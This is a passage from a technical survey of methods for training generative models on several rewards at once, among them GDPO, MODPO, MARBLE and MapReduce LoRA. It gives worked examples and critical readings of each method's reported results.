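One reward can outweigh another partly because its scale is larger. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a language model to call external tools using two rewards. One is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. The other measures whether the calls are correct and ranges from −3 to 3. Suppose one answer has the right format and scores −1 for correctness, while another has the wrong format and scores 1. The totals are 0 and 1, so the second answer gets the higher total reward, although nobody decided that two points of correctness matter more than the format.

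The other cause is that some criteria are harder to satisfy than others, which matters even when all the rewards have the same scale. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the model learns from a reward only if the answers differ on it. Early in training, some answers usually satisfy an easy criterion but none satisfies a hard one, so the whole signal comes from the easy one. Liu and colleagues report that a model often concentrates on the easy reward whatever the weights are, and that even a large weight on the hard reward may not correct this.

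Wi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation*, found a related problem in image models. Their prompts request several features at once, such as the number, colour and style of objects, and each feature has its own reward. They generated ten images per prompt and calculated the correlations between rewards across them. Prompts that requested more features had more negatively correlated pairs of rewards, meaning that images with one requested feature tended to lack another.

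Their remedy sets the weights separately for each prompt. The weight of reward k is proportional to exp(1 − αₖ), where αₖ is its average correlation with the other rewards. Three rewards with average correlations of 0.5, 0 and −0.2 get weights of 0.21, 0.35 and 0.43, so the reward that conflicts most with the others gets the largest weight. This can't help with a feature that appears in none of the images, because the reward for that feature is constant and gives no signal under any weight.

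### Normalising each reward before adding

GRPO has a further problem with sums. Take two answers and two criteria, each worth one point. The worse answer satisfies neither criterion. The better answer satisfies either one or both, so the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second case, so the difference disappears. GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward first and then adds the results:

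| Better answer satisfies | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Both criteria | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers. GDPO then normalises the summed advantages over the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

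Normalising first also favours rare successes. In a group of 16 answers, the only one to satisfy a hard criterion gets an advantage of 3.75 for it, while 15 that satisfy an easy criterion get 0.25 each. In a plain sum, both successes are worth one point. This effect probably matters more in practice than the two-answer example because it counters the dominance of easy rewards.

Liu and colleagues measure the benefit by counting how many different advantage values each method can produce, and GDPO produces many more. However, one of their examples doesn't show GDPO giving non-zero advantages, as they say it does, if the rewards have equal weights. Three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. GDPO's advantages are non-zero for each reward separately, but they cancel exactly when it adds them.

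The method also changes what the weights mean. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as dividing its weight by that standard deviation, which differs between prompts and changes during training. The final model therefore may not maximise the weighted sum the developer specified. The same is true of ParetoSlider's late scalarisation.

In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 4,000 examples, five times with each method. The median GDPO run ended with higher rewards for both format and correctness than the median GRPO run. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases in the table. In this experiment it matched GDPO on correctness, but the model failed to learn the format.

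The mathematics experiment is closer to a real trade-off, because it rewards both correct answers and staying under a length limit. The correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, GDPO's accuracy was up to 6.3 per cent higher for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and up to 2.3 per cent higher for one with four billion, and more of its answers were short. A third experiment, on writing code, added a reward for avoiding bugs, and GDPO again did better than GRPO.

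When one reward clearly has priority, Liu and colleagues recommend making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. For example, an answer gets points for brevity only if its correctness score reaches a threshold. This improved the prioritised reward more than raising its weight did. The method is closer to the floors discussed earlier than to a weighted sum, because brevity cannot make up for a wrong answer.

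### A margin for the other rewards

DPO has no advantages to normalise, since it learns from pairs of answers. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends it to several rewards. Suppose a developer has preference pairs for quality 1 and a reward model for quality 2. At the optimum under a KL penalty,

w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that is the same for all answers to x.

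Solving for r₁ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the MODPO loss:

−log σ( (1/w₁) · [β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) − w₂ · (r₂(x, y⁺) − r₂(x, y⁻))] ).

The last term in the square brackets is the margin, which is the preferred answer's lead on quality 2 multiplied by that quality's weight. Everything else is DPO with a factor of 1/w₁. Each additional quality adds another term of the same kind as the margin.

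Suppose both weights are one half, and the preferred answer is one point more helpful but two points less harmless. The margin is −1. The loss is then lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Training therefore makes this answer less likely relative to the other one, even though it is labelled as preferred. This is correct, because the weighted sum favours the other answer by half a point. Ordinary DPO on the same pair would make the preferred answer relatively more likely.

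MODPO therefore needs no reinforcement learning, but it fixes the weights before training. The factor 1/w₁ grows without limit as w₁ approaches zero, so the preference pairs should be about a quality with a substantial weight.

### Discounting the objections of a minority

Tan and colleagues object that methods which respect every reward at every step get stuck. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, lets a reward fall if the others gain enough. It uses PPO with a separate value estimate, and hence a separate advantage, for each reward. When reward k has a negative advantage and the others have a positive combined advantage S, the algorithm multiplies the negative one by

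mₖ = 2 / (1 + exp(S/τ)).

This factor is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 as S grows. The temperature τ controls how quickly it falls.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for harmlessness, with equal weights and τ at 0.5. The weighted sum is −0.25, so ordinary training would make the token less probable. The leniency factor shrinks −1.5 to −0.36, which raises the sum to +0.32. The update then makes the token more probable. The same would happen if the two advantages were swapped.

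The theory doesn't establish that this leads to a better front. Tan and colleagues call a point a trap if no small change improves the weighted sum but some rewards could still gain a lot at another's expense. For a model with one parameter θ and equally weighted rewards −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)², θ = 0 is the exact optimum and lies on the Pareto front. But it is also a trap by this definition, because each reward could still rise at the other's expense. The same is true of nearly every point on the front when two rewards conflict. The convergence proof also assumes that advantages shrink to zero near the optimum, and this assumption removes the leniency.

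Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, giving the two objectives equal weight. Their model scored higher on both objectives than GAPO, which uses the multiple-gradient method, and Rewards-in-Context, according to the reward models used in training. It scored 1.93 for helpfulness and 0.18 for harmlessness, compared with 1.72 and −0.33 for GAPO and 1.42 and −0.10 for Rewards-in-Context.

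The researchers tested each method at six sets of weights to draw its Pareto front. On BeaverTails, their method's hypervolume was about 31.7 per cent higher than Rewards-in-Context's, and its spread was 1.4 against 0.6. Their method also had the highest hypervolume in the plots for the Anthropic data. It needs a separate training run for each set of weights, whereas Rewards-in-Context covers all six sets with one model.

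Two details make these leads less convincing. The merged model from Rewarded Soups scored −0.68 for helpfulness, below both of the experts it averaged, which scored −0.35 and 1.91. Averaging should do at least as well as choosing an expert at random, so either the experts had moved too far apart or something was wrong with the baseline. The results also vary erratically with τ. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the combined score was 2.72 at τ = 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. Random variation between runs might produce this pattern, but a smooth effect of leniency wouldn't. The experiments are listed as using τ = 0.5, which scored worst of the five values in that test.

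The method scores above 0.9 on preference compliance, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the reward vector. This measure has a different weakness because it depends on where each reward has its zero. At equal weights, the scores of 1.93 and 0.18 give a compliance of 0.77. Adding ten points to both rewards would raise it to almost 1 without changing any answers.

### Adding randomness to an image generator

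GRPO raises the probability of every step that led to a good result. A language model gives each token a probability, but a flow model's usual sampler is deterministic once it has drawn the starting noise, so its steps have no probabilities for training to raise.

Flow-GRPO (2025) solves this by adding noise at every step, as Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Flow-Map GRPO*, explain. The ordinary sampler moves a sample x in the direction u that the network predicts, so that dx = u dt. Flow-GRPO replaces this with

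dx = [u + ½σ² ∇ log p(x)] dt + σ dW,

where dW is random noise, σ sets its strength and p is the distribution of samples at that moment. The noise alone would spread the samples too widely. The middle term, which pulls each sample towards more probable regions, compensates exactly. If the samples follow a standard bell curve and u is zero, for instance, the pull is −½σ²x, and the variance stays at 1 however long the process runs. In the limit of small steps, the random sampler therefore produces the same distribution of pictures as the original one.

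Each short step now has a bell-shaped distribution around a mean μ that depends on the network, with variance σ²Δt. The ratio that GRPO needs is that of the new density to the old one, and its logarithm is

(‖x′ − μ_old‖² − ‖x′ − μ_new‖²) / (2σ²Δt),

where x′ is the sample after the step. When a finished picture scores above its group's average, training moves the means towards the steps that produced it.

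DanceGRPO (2025) also uses random exploration to apply GRPO to visual generation. Running and training on every noisy step is slow, so the later MixGRPO adds noise in only a short window of steps and keeps the rest deterministic. This kind of random exploration fails for generators that turn noise into an image in a few long steps, because the distribution of outcomes from a long step is generally not Gaussian. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the sample forward to a later point and sampling randomly back from there.

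These techniques let developers use any reward on images, but they don't show how to combine several. In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 training samples for a model that renders text in images and found that the rewards gave conflicting signals in 50 of them.

### Selecting undominated images

In each training batch, Parrot (2024) finds the images that no other image dominates and learns only from those, so an image that scores poorly on every reward has no influence.

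POCA (Pareto-optimal curriculum alignment) also uses the worst images. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images, and the algorithm finds the undominated ones. It then reverses the sign of every score and repeats the search to find the images that dominate no others. GRPO trains the model on the images in these two sets, and the remaining images get an advantage of zero.

This filter can discard very little. Applied to the five chatbots in the earlier table, it would put A, B and C in the good set and A, D and E in the bad set, so it would discard none of them. A belongs to both sets because its trade-off is so extreme that it neither dominates another chatbot nor is dominated by one. In the algorithm as printed, an image in both sets keeps its ordinary advantage, so the combined reward still decides whether training encourages it. Even if three rewards ranked 16 images independently,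 about 6.5 of the images would be undominated on average, and conflict between the rewards increases that number.

Learning from undominated images also doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal model, because a model can be dominated even when none of its outputs are, as in the earlier example of random mixing.

The second part of POCA orders the training prompts by difficulty, which it measures by how accurately the current model writes the requested text. Easy prompts make up 60 per cent of the first stage and 10 per cent of the last. Fan and colleagues started from AnyText, an open generator for pictures containing text, and used three rewards: text accuracy, CLIP for the match with the prompt, and HPS for visual appeal. These are the results on English prompts after 300 steps:

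| Method | Sentences correct | CLIP | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyText | 0.704 | 0.883 | 0.262 |
| GRPO on an equal sum | 0.725 | 0.897 | 0.271 |
| Pareto selection only | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.270 |
| POCA | 0.765 | 0.899 | 0.269 |

All three training methods dominate the starting model, but POCA doesn't dominate GRPO trained on the sum of the rewards, because POCA's HPS score is slightly lower. The same is true on Chinese prompts. Two thirds of POCA's gain in text accuracy over GRPO comes from the ordering of prompts, which doesn't involve Pareto fronts. That ordering uses only text accuracy, so it isn't surprising that text accuracy gained most.

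### Calibrating rewards and choosing pairs

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) combines dominance with learning from pairs. Its method, CaPO, first replaces each image's raw score with its expected win rate against images that the starting model generates for the same prompt. An image expected to win 90 per cent of those comparisons gets 0.9, whatever the reward model's original scale. This makes scores comparable across prompts as well as rewards, since a score that is excellent for a crowded street scene may be mediocre for a single apple.

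CaPO then uses Pareto fronts among the calibrated scores to select pairs of images for training. It fits the model to the difference between the two images' calibrated scores, whereas DPO uses only which image is better. Because the calibrated scores are win rates against images from the starting model, two images that both beat nearly all of those get almost the same score, and the training signal weakens as the model improves on its starting point. This may protect against over-optimisation, but it also limits how far the method can raise any one reward.

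### Combining the gradients

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARBLE*, balance the gradients and leave the images as they are. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. GenEval checks for the right objects and arrangement, OCR reads the text in the picture, CLIPScore measures the match with the prompt, and PickScore and HPS predict human preferences. Many images give information about only a few of these rewards. For instance, a picture of a cat with no text in it gives no information about spelling.

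MARBLE builds on DiffusionNFT, the training method that ParetoSlider also uses, and proceeds as follows:

1. Standardise each reward within the images for a prompt, and compute a separate gradient for each reward.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that no reward dominates through size.
3. Find the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length, as the multiple-gradient method does. A small step in this direction lowers no reward.
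4. Restore the usual step size and add the KL penalty separately.

Computing five gradients per step is slow, so MARBLE computes new weights only every tenth step and smooths them over time. On the other steps, it applies the latest weights to the standardised rewards and computes one gradient. Training then runs at 97 per cent of the speed of a weighted sum, compared with 56 per cent for the full procedure.

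The shortcut loses the guarantee because the algorithm computes the weights from gradients rescaled to equal length, then applies them to the gradients at their original lengths. With two rewards, the shortest weighted average of equal-length gradients always has equal weights. In the earlier example, with gradients (5, 1) and (−1, 1), equal weights give the step (2, 1), which lowers the second reward.

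The table shows the scores on the five training rewards. In the row for sequential stages, DiffusionNFT trained its model on one reward after another, with a hand-made schedule. The last three rows come from a separate test of MARBLE's components.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
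| Sequential stages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |
| MARBLE, repeated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 22.62 | 0.283 | 0.355 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 |
| New weights every step | 0.92 | 0.92 | 21.32 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

MARBLE dominates the weighted sum, but not the sequential schedule, which does better on PickScore and CLIPScore. The weighted sum's main losses are on PickScore and CLIPScore, where it ends up below the starting model. Scale is a likely reason, since GenEval and OCR range from 0 to 1 while CLIPScore changes by hundredths. Zhao and colleagues say instead that the weighted sum does much worse on the specialist rewards, GenEval and OCR.

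The component test suggests that gradient balancing explains only part of the improvement. The version with fixed equal weights adds up separately standardised rewards, much as GDPO does, and clearly beats the weighted sum on PickScore and HPS. Adaptive weights then add seven points each on GenEval and OCR. But the version that recomputes the weights at every step, and so stays closest to the theory, does about as badly as the weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues blame noise in weights computed from single batches. They got their best results by finishing with a short stage of equal weights, which the theory doesn't call for.

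The MARBLE paper reports that the weighted-sum update opposed at least one reward's gradient in 80 per cent of batches, while MARBLE's update never did. This confirms that the algorithm does what it should, but it doesn't measure success, because on a Pareto front any step that raises one reward has to lower another.

### Moving images towards a front

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set separate targets for each prompt because the best attainable scores differ between prompts. Before training, they generate 50 images for each prompt and use the reward vectors of the undominated images as targets. During training, a loss moves the dominated images among the model's new outputs towards these targets.

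Optimal transport assigns each image to a target. Here it minimizes the total squared distance between the reward vectors of the images and their targets, and every target must receive its share of images. Suppose that two images score (1, 2) and (2, 1) and that the targets are (2, 5) and (5, 2). Sending each image to the nearer target gives a total of 10 + 10 = 20, while the opposite assignment gives 32. Images thus keep their relative strengths as they improve, and they don't all move to the same target. Training on this loss doesn't require reinforcement learning, since the gradient passes through the reward models and the last two denoising steps.

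Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking, their term for over-optimisation, to training every prompt towards the same upper bound. But in the loss they give for older methods, the bound is a constant from which the rewards are subtracted, so it has no effect on the gradient. A more plausible explanation is that minimising the older loss always favours higher rewards, whereas the squared distance to a target falls to zero as an image reaches it.

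The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and four reward models. CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well an image matches the prompt, while HPS and HP predict human preference. These rewards conflict. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7 per cent and lowered the HP score by 4 per cent. GPT-4o monitors training for early signs of reward hacking, removes the responsible reward model and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. It removed CLIP and HPS, and the final stage trained on only ICT and HP, with targets taken from the best images in the current batch.

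To evaluate the result, Ba and colleagues count how often a new image beats the starting model's image on several rewards at once. This joint domination rate partly answers the objection that dominance between average scores says little about individual prompts. The table gives the percentage of images that beat the starting model's:

| Method | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | ICT and HP | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
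| Expert for HP | 52 | 90 | 44 | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3) | 51 | 56 | 47 | 86 | 28 | 13 |
| Merged experts, equal weights | 51 | 54 | 42 | 82 | 27 | 11 |
| Optimal transport | 56 | 85 | 44 | 62 | 48 | 17 |

The weights in the second row are in the order ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS. Optimal transport has the highest joint rates, and only 2.4 per cent of its images are worse on all four rewards. Its lead is largest on ICT and HP, the two rewards that the final stage kept. If wins on those two were unrelated, their separate rates of 56 and 85 per cent would give the same joint rate of 48 per cent, so the joint rate adds little information. On CLIP, the method loses to the starting model more often than it wins, and its HPS rate is far below that of the weighted sum. The result is a different compromise that favours the reward models the method's developers trust.

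They have some grounds for that trust, because ICT and HP predicted human choices in about 88 per cent of test pairs, compared with 73 per cent for HPS and 60 per cent for CLIP. But ICT and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work with the same first author. Ba and colleagues also plot Pareto fronts for three prompts, and their method's fronts lie outside those of its rivals. Each front consists of 50 images from one model, so it shows how good that model's best images are. A user who wanted a different balance would still need another training run.

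## Repeated merging tested on images, video and text

Averaging experts lets a user choose the balance between preferences after training, but it weakens each expert's gains. In one experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an expert tuned for PickScore raised that score from 21.78 to 23.36, while an equal average of this expert and two others reached only 22.28. *MapReduce LoRA*, published in November 2025 and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, proposes training new experts from the average, averaging those, and repeating the process. The researchers tested this on two image generators, a video generator and a language model.

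### Train, average, fold in, repeat

The name comes from a scheme for splitting a computation across many machines, which work separately in the "map" stage and pool their results in the "reduce" stage. Each round has four steps:

1. Freeze the base model and train one LoRA adapter for each reward, in parallel.
2. Average the adapters, by default with equal coefficients.
3. Add the average to the base model's parameters and reset the adapters to zero.
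4. Make the result the new reference model for the KL penalty and start the next round from it.

With only one round, the method is the same as Rewarded Soups. From the second round on, each expert starts from a model that already has part of what the other experts learned, so it has less to undo.

The fourth step also loosens the KL penalty. The penalty applies only to distance from the latest merge, so over several rounds the model can move much further from the original than it could in a single run with the same penalty. MOPO has the same effect because it regularly changes its reference model.

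The second step can mean two things. Averaging the factors B and A of two adapters gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂),

whereas averaging the full updates gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The pseudocode averages the adapters without specifying which is meant. It may matter little: *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) compared the two on experts that shared a pre-trained model, and full updates did only slightly better.

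The researchers vary the coefficients only in the latest round to offer a choice of trade-offs. Earlier rounds all average the experts equally, so every point on a front shares the same base model. After each round, they test thirteen mixtures of three experts and eleven of each pair.

### What the convergence argument covers

The researchers support the method with a convergence argument that treats each expert's training as a proximal step. Starting from parameters x, the expert for reward fᵢ moves to the θ that maximises

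fᵢ(θ) − ‖θ − x‖² / (2η).

The second term acts as the KL penalty, and a small step size η keeps the expert close to x. One round takes this step for every reward and averages the results. By this argument, any point that a round leaves unchanged is a stationary point of the average reward.

Even if this were right, it would apply to only one objective, the average, and so to only one model. It wouldn't show that the method reaches a whole Pareto front, and it doesn't cover changing the coefficients only in the last round.

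The claim about unchanged points is also false in general. Take a model with one parameter and two rewards:

- f₁ = −(9/2)(x − 1)²
- f₂ = −(1/2)(x + 1)²

The average of the two rewards is highest at x = 0.8. With a step size of 1/9, the first expert moves from x to (1 + x)/2 and the second to (9x − 1)/10, so averaging them takes x to 0.7x + 0.2 each round. Only x = 2/3 (about 0.667) stays unchanged. If the model starts at the optimum of 0.8, the first expert moves up to 0.9 and the second down to 0.62, and their average is 0.76. The two rewards have equally steep, opposite slopes at 0.8, but the first reward's slope shrinks faster as its expert nears the peak, so that expert moves less far.

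The error is modest here. Every x between −1 and 1 is Pareto optimal, because moving either way raises one reward and lowers the other, so 0.667 is still on the front. It is the best point for weights of 0.36 and 0.64 instead of equal ones. The average reward at 0.667 is −0.94, against −0.90 at the equal-weight optimum. Merging two fully trained experts once would give x = 0 and an average of −2.5, so repeated merging achieves most of the possible improvement even though it misses that optimum.

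A smaller step brings the settling point closer to the optimum but slows convergence. At η = 1/90, the settling point is 0.784, and each round closes only 5 per cent of the remaining distance, compared with 30 per cent at η = 1/9.

Researchers had already analysed this kind of procedure in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the copies. *FedSplit* (2020) shows that averaged proximal steps settle where the gradients of smoothed versions of the functions, called Moreau envelopes, add up to zero. In the example, smoothing cuts the curvature of the steep reward from 9 to 4.5 but that of the flat one only from 1 to 0.9, which gives the flat reward more relative influence on the result. The original and smoothed problems have the same solution when all the functions have the same best point, but in that case there is no trade-off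 between the rewards.

*An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which the procedure does solve the original problem. First, the functions must be convex (concave, for rewards). Second, the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A running average of the models then converges to a correct solution. Large networks don't meet the first condition, and MapReduce LoRA has no schedule designed to meet the second. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, for instance, the PickScore expert trained for 1,250 steps in the first round, then 600, 1,550 and 2,200.

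Shrinking the steps also works only if all the experts take steps of the same size. If the second expert's step in the example is always four times the first's, the settling point approaches 0.38 as both shrink. In the Stable Diffusion experiments, the KL penalty was 0.01 for PickScore and 0.04 for the other two rewards, and first-round training ranged from 1,600 to 4,500 steps, so averaging these experts equally doesn't give the rewards equal weight.

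With more than one parameter, repeated merging can settle at a point that is not on the Pareto front. In the two-parameter example that Xie and colleagues used to motivate Bone Soups, repeated merging with a step size of 1/8 settles at (2, −0.43), where the rewards are −3.04 and −2.31. Both rewards are higher at (1.9, −0.48), where they are −3.00 and −2.29. The two rewards average −2.67 after repeated merging, which is still much better than the −3.5 after a single midpoint merge. The best possible average is −2.6.

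### Scores on the training rewards

The image rewards were GenEval for objects and their arrangement, PickScore for human preference, and OCR for rendered text. The video rewards were the visual-quality and motion-quality scores from the VideoAlign reward model. The language model had two tasks with two rewards each, following the set-up of Bone Soups. One task rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and the other rewarded faithful and preferred summaries.

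The table lists scores in the order of the rewards in its first row. The researchers also trained two joint baselines on a mixture of the three image prompt sets. In the first, each image gets only the reward for its prompt set. In the second, images for GenEval and OCR prompts get the average of that reward and PickScore.

| | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev | HunyuanVideo | Llama-2 7B |
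|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | GenEval / PickScore / OCR | GenEval / PickScore / OCR | Visual / motion | Two pairs |
| Training of experts | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | PPO |
| Rounds | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Starting model | 0.68 / 21.78 / 0.601 | 0.67 / 22.01 / 0.573 | 3.25 / 0.95 | plots only |
| Expert, first reward | 0.93 / 21.85 / 0.658 | 0.90 / 22.06 / 0.692 | 4.37 / 1.20 | not given |
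| Expert, second reward | 0.76 / 23.36 / 0.716 | 0.70 / 23.57 / 0.723 | 3.80 / 1.66 | not given |
| Expert, third reward | 0.68 / 21.80 / 0.934 | 0.68 / 22.00 / 0.971 | none | none |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.79 / 22.28 / 0.805 | 0.77 / 22.50 / 0.868 | 4.13 / 1.43 | plots only |
| Bone Soups | not given | not given | not given | plots only |
| Joint, own reward | 0.91 / 22.07 / 0.942 | 0.88 / 22.03 / 0.932 | not given | not given |
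| Joint, PickScore added | 0.67 / 21.83 / 0.641 | 0.88 / 22.11 / 0.952 | not given | not given |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 / 22.55 / 0.923 | 0.89 / 22.95 / 0.957 | 4.81 / 1.81 | plots only |
| MapReduce LoRA and RaTE | 0.92 / 22.78 / 0.936 | not given | not given | not given |

RaTE, in the last row, is a separate technique that adds learned tokens to the prompt.

On both image generators, MapReduce LoRA dominates Rewarded Soups. On FLUX it also dominates both joint runs, although its 0.01 lead on GenEval is too small to mean much. GenEval has 553 prompts, and if each counts as one pass or fail, a score near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.013. On Stable Diffusion, the first joint run beats MapReduce LoRA on GenEval and OCR but trails it on PickScore, so neither dominates the other. The second joint run barely changed the starting model, which looks like a failed run, since the same recipe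 worked well on FLUX.

The abstract in the CVPR listing for *MapReduce LoRA* gives the gains as percentages: 36.1, 4.6 and 55.7 for Stable Diffusion and 32.7, 4.3 and 67.1 for FLUX. The Stable Diffusion figures include RaTE and the FLUX figures don't. The percentages also make the PickScore gains look tiny, because that score starts at about 22. A fairer scale is how much of each first-round expert's gain the merged model keeps on that expert's own reward:

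| Method | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Rewarded Soups | 44% | 31% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion, MapReduce LoRA | 88% | 49% | 97% |
| FLUX, Rewarded Soups | 43% | 32% | 74% |
| FLUX, MapReduce LoRA | 96% | 61% | 96% |

By this measure, PickScore remains the hardest score to preserve. Repeated merging also shows its clearest advantage over joint training on PickScore. The researchers repeated the first joint run on Stable Diffusion with ten different proportions of the three prompt sets, and the results stayed in a small region with limited PickScore gains.

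Most of the GenEval improvement on Stable Diffusion came from two of the test's six categories. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other rose from 0.23 to 0.81, and the score for producing the right number of objects rose from 0.55 to 0.93. The score for single objects was already 1.00.

On video, by contrast, the merged model beats both experts at their own specialities. The two rewards hardly conflict: training for visual quality also raised motion quality from 0.95 to 1.20, and training for motion raised visual quality from 3.25 to 3.80. Gains from successive rounds can therefore add up. The merged model also had more training. Its three rounds came to 440 steps for visual quality and 455 for motion, while the first-round experts trained for only about 200 steps each, so training a single expert for longer might have closed part of the gap. The scores come from 1,024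 held-out prompts, with four clips for each.

The evidence for Llama-2 7B consists of plots, in which MapReduce LoRA's points lie outside those of Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups on both tasks, and each of the three rounds improves on the one before. The researchers took the results for the other two methods from the Bone Soups paper and trained their own starting model and experts on the same data with the same settings. The original abstract gave gains of 43.4 per cent in helpfulness and 136.7 per cent in harmlessness, but the abstract in the CVPR listing omits them. Percentage gains mean little for such rewards because their zero point is arbitrary.

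### How the front moves from round to round

The table shows what happens to the front on Stable Diffusion. It gives the equal average after each of the first three rounds, then the lowest and highest score on each reward among the thirteen mixtures tested.

| Round | Equal average | GenEval range | PickScore range | OCR range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 / 22.28 / 0.805 | 0.68–0.93 | 21.80–23.36 | 0.658–0.934 |
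| 2 | 0.84 / 22.44 / 0.871 | 0.74–0.92 | 21.99–23.21 | 0.793–0.945 |
| 3 | 0.88 / 22.55 / 0.908 | 0.78–0.92 | 22.13–23.24 | 0.850–0.954 |

The middle of the front improves a lot, while the ends hardly move. The worst OCR score rises from 0.658 to 0.850, but the best rises only from 0.934 to 0.954. A bad choice therefore hurts the user less, but the range of options is also narrower, much as with VC-Soup's filtered experts. For someone who cares only about PickScore, the first-round expert is still the best choice on Stable Diffusion, while on FLUX the third-round expert is better, at 23.90 against 23.57.

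On video, the trade-off between motion and visual quality has almost disappeared by the third round. Shifting all the weight from the motion expert to the visual expert raises visual quality from 4.59 to 5.03 and lowers motion quality only from 1.84 to 1.75. Many users would probably prefer more weight on the visual expert than in the equal average used for the main results, which isn't a natural optimum here.

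These scores can also be used to test the working hypothesis behind Rewarded Soups, that averaging parameters does at least as well as choosing an expert at random. In the first round on Stable Diffusion, the merged model scored 22.28 on PickScore, slightly below the 22.34 that a random choice among the three experts would average. FLUX had a similar but smaller shortfall. By the third round, the merged model beat the random choice on all three rewards on both generators. On Stable Diffusion, it scored 0.88 on GenEval, where a random choice would average 0.84. This fits Xu and colleagues' bound, in which the possible loss from merging grows with the squared distance between experts. Later rounds on Stable Diffusion were mostly shorter and started from a shared model that was already good at all three tasks, which would tend to keep the experts closer together.

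Some mixtures are dominated by others from the same round. In FLUX's second round, the OCR expert alone scored 0.953 on OCR and 22.12 on PickScore. Replacing 30 per cent of it with the PickScore expert raised PickScore to 22.52 without changing the OCR score. The researchers attribute this case to short training, since the OCR expert had 650 steps in that round after 1,250 in the first. They list other causes as measurement noise, the uneven shape of the rewards, and partly overlapping rewards, where training for one at first improves the other.

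### More merges and more rewards

Four rounds use more training than one. On Stable Diffusion, the experts trained for 20,200 steps in total, compared with 10,200 for the Rewarded Soups baseline, which is the first merge. The researchers therefore ran a separate test that fixed the total number of steps and varied only the number of merges.

| Comparison at equal total steps | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
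|---|---|---|---|
| Ten merges against one | +11.84% | +1.56% | +10.72% |
| Ten merges against four | +1.12% | +0.57% | +0.03% |

Extra training alone therefore can't explain the lead over Rewarded Soups. The first four merges produce nearly all the improvement on GenEval and OCR, while PickScore continues to rise a little after that. The researchers released a Stable Diffusion adapter, SHI Labs' *SD3.5M MapReduce LoRA merge k4*, whose name matches the four-merge version.

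The test doesn't isolate the effect of averaging more often, because two other things change with it. According to the pseudocode, each merge also resets the reference model, so the KL penalty is effectively looser with ten merges than with one. Each round also adds a new low-rank change to the base model. One rank-32 adapter can alter a matrix in at most 32 independent directions, but ten rounds of adapters can alter it in at least ten times as many. A run that reset the reference model and folded in its adapter on the same schedule, but trained on a weighted sum, would separate these explanations.

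The researchers also trained on five rewards, adding VQAScore, which checks an image against its prompt, and MPS, a model of human preferences. They had used both only for evaluation in the three-reward experiments. After three merges, all five scores had improved: GenEval by 22 per cent, PickScore by 3, OCR by 44, VQAScore by 6 and MPS by 7. The result was better than that of a single merge of the same five experts.

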